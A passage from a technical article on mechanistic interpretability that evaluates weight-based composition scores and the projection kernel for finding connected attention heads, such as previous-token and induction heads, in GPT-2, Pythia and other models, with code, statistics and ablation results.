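previous  = layer0.diagonal(-1, 1, 2).mean(-1)
induction = layer1.diagonal(-(T - 1), 1, 2)[:, 2:].mean(-1)

K = model.all_composition_scores("K")[0, :, 1, :]   # writer, reader
chance = model.cfg.d_model ** -0.5
```

The slice `[:, 2:]` drops two diagonal entries that belong to the first block. If the explanation of induction holds for this model, the largest entries of K should be for pairs in which the writer has a high previous-token score and the reader has a high induction score. Those entries need to be compared with the rest of the table as well as with `chance`, because most pairs in a trained model differ from chance.

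Even when a pair has a high K score and both heads behave as expected, the link between them still needs to be tested. Removing the previous-token head entirely is an imprecise test, because other heads may also use its output. Subtracting its output only from the input to the induction head's keys, as Adhikari did in a smaller model, isolates K-composition. If the link is real, this subtraction should reduce the induction head's attention to B.

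Weight-based scores have one advantage over gradient methods, which estimate a component's importance from how much a tiny change in it would alter the output. An induction head often puts nearly all its attention on one token. Elhage and colleagues point out that the softmax is then saturated, so a small change in the key has almost no effect, and a gradient method may assign little importance to the previous-token head on which the attention depends. The composition score doesn't involve the softmax, so it avoids this problem.

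### Later results

Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads through K-composition with a previous-token head. Attempts to use composition scores to find these pairs of previous-token and induction heads have had mixed results.

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the two-layer analysis on attn-only-2l, the TransformerLens model used in the code above. They took the two strongest previous-token heads in the first layer and the two strongest induction heads in the second, and expected both previous-token heads to have high K scores with the top induction head. Only one of them did, while many pairs with no known connection scored relatively high. The projection kernel, which ignores how strongly the weights act along each direction, was high for both expected pairs and low for all others.

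The low score has two possible explanations. The composition score may have missed a real connection, because it largely ignores directions with small singular values and the heads may communicate along those directions. Or the low score may be right because the induction head makes little use of the second previous-token head. The key-side subtraction could show which explanation is correct, but attention patterns can't, because a head can attend to the previous token without supplying the induction head's keys.

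Wang followed the scores through the training of Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B. Within the first thousand steps, between 61 and 84 percent of pairs rose significantly above chance on K- and Q-composition, and none fell below it. Pairs below chance first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their number grew until the end of training. Induction heads tend to form abruptly, with a sudden drop in prediction error, but these percentages can't show when that happened because they count every pair of heads. Since most pairs have above-chance K scores early in training, such a score is poor evidence of an induction circuit. Dating the circuit would require tracking a particular pair's K score alongside the later head's induction score.

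The strongest result in an ordinary language model comes from GPT-2 small, where Wang identified five induction heads by their behaviour and ranked all the earlier heads by their K-composition with each one. The previous-token head L4H11 ranked first for all five. The induction heads are all in layer 5 or later, so each ranking included at least 60 heads, and this agreement between weights and behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance.

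However, L4H11 may be less specific to induction than it looks. Using the projection kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that what L4H11 writes overlaps strongly with what the keys of many later heads read. If its composition scores with most later heads are also high, that alone could explain why it ranks first for the five induction heads. Comparing its rank for induction heads with its rank for other heads in the same layers would show how much of the result is specific to induction.

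## How far the scores can be trusted in larger models

Elhage and colleagues could inspect all 144 pairs of heads in their two-layer model. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs for each kind of composition and Pythia-6.9B has about 508,000, so the scores are useful in these models only if they narrow the search. Selecting the pairs that score above chance doesn't narrow it much. Wang found that 84 percent of pairs in Pythia-6.9B and 55 percent in GPT-2 small scored significantly above chance on K-composition.

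### Selecting exceptional pairs

Wang therefore builds a stricter rule on the second baseline, which compares each score with the median of its group of similar pairs:

1. Convert each score's distance above that median into a p-value, the probability that a normal distribution would give a value at least as high.
2. For each kind of composition, sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keep the first k pairs.

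The second step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries (pairs whose scores are ordinary for their group) to 5 percent of the selected pairs. It doesn't test whether the model uses the connection. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates (9,504 pairs times three kinds of composition) remain, or 3.7 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, 115,793 remain, or 7.6 percent.

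To test the selection, Wang linked any two heads with at least one selected connection and ran a standard algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The algorithm divided the heads of GPT-2 small into five groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three main name-copying heads from the Mary-and-John task, although the grouping used only the weights.

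Wang then froze the outputs of those 30 heads at their average values, and measured in-context copying as the drop in prediction error from a block of 128 random tokens to an exact repeat of it. Freezing the 30 heads removed 94.7 percent of that drop, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

Part of this result follows from choosing a community that contains the five induction heads, since freezing those alone removes 60.8 percent. The other 25 heads are better evidence, because freezing them together removes 72.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for matched random sets. Grouping heads by their weights therefore found heads that matter for copying and that a search for the five strongest induction patterns had missed. Some of these may be weaker induction heads.

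The same experiment shows why a high score does not measure importance. Freezing only L4H11, the previous-token head that ranks first for K-composition with all five induction heads, removes just 1.9 percent. Freezing the other 24 heads without it removes 13.5 percent, while freezing all 25 removes 72.9 percent, so L4H11 and the other heads probably back each other up.

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The figures are percentages of copying removed, and a figure above 100 means that the model predicted the repeat worse than the original block:

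| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

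GPT-2 medium gives the clearest result, because its five induction heads hardly matter on their own. GPT-Neo loses most of its copying when almost any set of heads is frozen, and Wang doesn't count it as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B the community is so large that the layer-matched sets had to include 222 of its heads, which probably explains why freezing those sets removed 90.5 percent of the copying. Freezing sets from outside the community removed little, but the community contains 43 percent of the model's heads, so identifying it doesn't narrow the search much.

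Wang's computer didn't have enough memory to run this experiment on Pythia-6.9B. The only intervention on that model deletes two of the residual stream's 4,096 directions. Wang pooled scores over all heads to find candidate directions, then chose the two most closely tied to position. Deleting them removes 89.5 percent of copying, but it also raises prediction error on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5,000. A model that damaged can't do much of anything, so this is weak evidence about copying in particular. In GPT-2 small, deleting two directions removes 92.3 percent of copying and raises prediction error by 1.6 nats, which divides that probability by about five.

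### Whether strong directions should count for more

Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the score itself. It weights each pair of directions by the singular values, so a few strong directions can decide the result. For most of the highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small, somewhere between 10 and 100 of the 4,096 terms in the weighted average account for most of the total. Their alternative, the projection kernel, gives every direction equal weight:

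```
PK  =  Σ_k Σ_l cos²θ_kl  =  ||U_r^T U_w||_F²
```

The columns of U_r are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the reader reads from, and the columns of U_w are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the writer writes to. In GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones, and its average for random subspaces is 64²/768, or about 5.3.

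In the four-dimensional example, the kernel is 1 for both K and Q, while the composition scores are 0.67 for K and 0.22 for Q. Turner and Strand's denominator changes these scores to 0.95 and 0.32, which corrects for the number of directions but keeps the threefold difference. The kernel's chance level is 2²/4 = 1, so neither link is above chance by that measure.

To compare the measures on real models, Yamagiwa and colleagues used heads with known roles in the Mary-and-John task. They ranked all pairs by each measure and checked how early the annotated heads appeared. They summarized the result as PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for a random one, about equal to the share of heads that have annotations. The table gives averages over Q, K and V:

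| Model | Annotated heads | Composition score | Single-matrix version | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36 of 144 (25%) | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.395 |
| BLOOM-560M | 44 of 384 (11%) | 0.141 | 0.224 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 41 of 336 (12%) | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.251 |

In GPT-2 small, the composition score does barely better than a random order. The kernel has the best average in all three models, but it isn't the best for every kind of composition. For V-composition in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, it scores 0.137, lower than the composition score's 0.156.

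However, the test checks whether the heads in a pair have known roles, not whether one reads the other's output. It counts a pair of annotated heads as a success even if they never interact, and it treats real connections that serve other tasks as failures. Layer position may also affect the outcome, because many of the annotated heads are in late layers while many of the top composition scores involve early ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the raw scores, without Wang's adjustment for the distance between layers.

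Wang's argument for building the K score from W_QK also supports keeping the weights, because the kernel fully counts key directions that the queries never match. If the weaker of the reader's two strengths in the four-dimensional example fell from 1 to 0.001, the writer's influence on the queries would almost disappear, but the kernel for Q would still be 1.

This argument is sound, but the single-matrix version in the table suggests that the weighting doesn't help find the annotated heads. That version multiplies the reader's W_Q, W_K or W_V directly by the writer's W_O, so its K score counts directions that the queries don't use. It still did better than the full score for both queries and keys in all three models, though only slightly in GPT-2 small. Its own defect is that it depends on how the model happens to divide W_QK into W_Q and W_K. In the four-dimensional example, the K score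 is 0.50 if the factor of 3 is in W_Q and 0.67 if it is in W_K, although the head behaves identically.

### The effect of folding

The comparison in GPT-2 small is also weakened by its use of the published weights without folding in layer normalization. Yamagiwa and colleagues separately checked how folding and centering affect the 60 strongest connections, 20 for each kind of composition. With the kernel, 57 of the 60 stayed on the list. With the composition score, only 16 did (1 for Q, 4 for K and 11 for V).

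Yamagiwa and colleagues read this as a point in the kernel's favour, since folding leaves the model's output unchanged. It certainly helps when comparing results from different papers, but the folded weights are the ones that describe what a head reads from the stream, so the scores from unfolded weights were partly wrong to begin with. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not repeat the head-detection test on folded weights, so the figure of 0.265 is for a form of the composition score that Wang's census doesn't use. The gap between the two measures could be larger or smaller after folding.

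The choice of software also matters more now, because in September 2026 version 4.0.0 of TransformerLens removed `HookedTransformer`, the class that folded weights by default. Code written for that class, including the induction-head search above, needs an earlier version or a rewrite that turns on compatibility mode.

### Splitting a head into single directions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick ran into the noise problem in 2024, in *Talking Heads*. They wanted to recover known connections in GPT-2 small from the weights, but whole-matrix scores did not make the right pairs stand out. The weighted-cosine identity shows how this can happen. If c_l is the reader's score with the writer's l-th output direction alone, then

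```
score²  =  Σ_l  q_l c_l²
```

The composition score averages a strong match on one direction with all the others. Suppose a writing head spreads its weight equally over 64 directions, and one of them has a score of 0.22 with the reading head, six times the chance level of 0.036. If the other 63 are at chance, the whole head scores 0.045, and many unrelated pairs of heads in a trained model score that high.

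Merullo and colleagues split the matrices into their singular directions and scored each direction separately. This revealed connections that the whole-matrix scores had obscured, including the one from the heads that signal a repeated name to the heads that copy names. Interventions based on these directions often improved the model's accuracy at recalling an item from a list by more than 20 percent, which is evidence that the model uses the directions.

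This result fits the complaint about strong directions, since a score dominated by a few of them will miss a channel that runs through a weaker one. The kernel doesn't solve that problem, because it also adds up all the directions. Scoring each direction separately solves it but requires many more comparisons, up to 64 for each pair of heads if only the writing head is split. It also assumes that the singular directions are meaningful, but when two singular values are nearly equal, their directions are nearly arbitrary within the plane they span.

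### A possible channel and one in use

All these measures describe the connections that the weights make possible, which Wang calls "potential connectivity, not traffic". They leave out three things that determine whether a channel carries any information.

The scores don't take activations into account. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the Frobenius norm gives the typical size of a matrix's output when the input varies equally in all directions. Real residual stream vectors vary much more in some directions than others, and in GPT-Neo-125M, 43 percent of the variance lies along a single dimension. A direction with a small singular value can matter a great deal if the stream is large along it, so the composition score's weighting of directions and the kernel's equal treatment of them may not match what happens on real text.

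The scores also don't depend on where the writing head attends. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the start token writes nearly the same vector at every position. Adding that vector to the reading head's keys raises or lowers all the attention scores from a given query equally. The softmax cancels this change, but the K-composition score can still be high.

Third, the scores omit MLP layers. Wang extends the formula to individual neurons, each of which reads one direction and writes another, so it can score the links from a head to a neuron and from that neuron to a later head. Whether a signal gets through both links depends on the neuron's nonlinear function. Induction is a favourable case for scores that cover only heads. When Wang ranked the twelve heads in each layer of GPT-2 small by how strongly earlier neurons write to them, four of the five induction heads were in the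 bottom three of their layer. Scores between heads may work less well for behaviours that rely more on MLPs, such as recalling facts.

A claim about a particular connection therefore needs an experiment that cuts that connection and nothing else, as Adhikari did by subtraction in a two-layer model. For K-composition in a larger model, the test could run as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and save the writer's output at every position, along with its average.
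2. Run it again, but replace the writer's output with its average when computing the reader's keys. Leave the reader's queries and values, and every other component's input, as they were.
3. Compare the reader's attention pattern with the first run, and then compare the model's predictions.
4. Repeat the test with other writers from the same layer that have lower K scores.

Wang recommends replacing a head's output with its average rather than simply subtracting the output, because later components may be calibrated to that average, and removing it can exaggerate the head's importance. Checking attention before predictions helps when heads can compensate for one another. If the reading head's attention shifts but the model's predictions stay the same, the connection is real and the model can compensate for its loss. If the attention doesn't change, the reading head isn't using the channel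 on those texts. This test would show which case applies to L4H11 and the induction heads. Wang's own ablations remove whole heads, so they don't test any single connection.

### Rotary position encoding and shared keys

If R_t is the rotation that rotary position encoding puts between queries and keys at distance t, the squared scores become

```
W_QK at distance t  =  W_Q^T R_t W_K

K:   tr( X^T (R_t^T g_Q R_t) X g_V ) / N        X = W_K W_O
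Q:   tr( X^T (R_t g_K R_t^T) X g_V ) / N        X = W_Q W_O

N  =  tr( R_t^T g_Q R_t g_K ) × tr( g_O g_V )
```

As before, W_O and g_V in the numerators and both matrices in the last trace come from the writer. The V score doesn't change. A K or Q score now depends on the distance between tokens, so one should compute it at the distances that matter for the behaviour in question, which for an induction head means a range of distances. Wang's formula contains no rotation, so the K and Q figures for the Pythia models are exact only for a token attending to itself. The projection kernel avoids this problem because the rotation happens after the head reads from the stream and leaves the subspaces unchanged.

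Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 14 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, each shared by seven heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues copied the shared matrices to each head and applied the usual formulas. This works, but for a given earlier head, the kernel then gives all seven heads in a group the same K value and the same V value. Composition scores differ within a group because each head has its own W_Q and W_O, but they are related. Seven high K scores may reflect a single match with the shared key matrix, in which case counting significant pairs would exaggerate the number of separate connections.

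Neither study covers models near the size of today's leading systems. Wang's largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, and Yamagiwa and colleagues studied only models with fewer than one billion.

### Computations spread over several heads

Scoring pairs of heads assumes that a head is a sensible unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given text and the rest can be removed in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. The behaviours they analysed this way included attention to the previous token, which is the first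 half of an induction circuit.

If several heads share a job, pairwise scores can mislead in either direction. Take two writers with the same attention pattern and OV matrices W_1 and W_2. Together they act like one head with the matrix W_1 + W_2, and for a reader matrix M,

```
||M (W_1 + W_2)||_F²  =  ||M W_1||_F²  +  ||M W_2||_F²  +  2 tr( (M W_1)^T M W_2 )
```

The pairwise scores depend only on the first two terms. If the last term is large and negative, the writers can each have high scores even though their effects on the reader cancel. If it is positive, several writers with unremarkable scores can add up to a strong signal. Computing the combined score directly requires first deciding which heads belong together.

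The model Bushnaq and colleagues studied is smaller than GPT-2 small, so their result doesn't establish how widely larger models spread their computations. Widely spread computations would fit the small effect of freezing L4H11 alone, but backup heads would explain that effect equally well.

The alternative is to replace heads with learned features, which are directions in the stream that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues broke attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku down into interactions between features at the two token positions. Their method describes what the model does on a particular prompt, whereas composition scores cover every connection the weights allow. Wang suggests combining the approaches by computing composition scores between features. A feature reads from the stream along one vector and writes along another, so it fits the existing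 formula. The score between two features is then the absolute value of the cosine similarity between one's writing vector and the other's reading vector.
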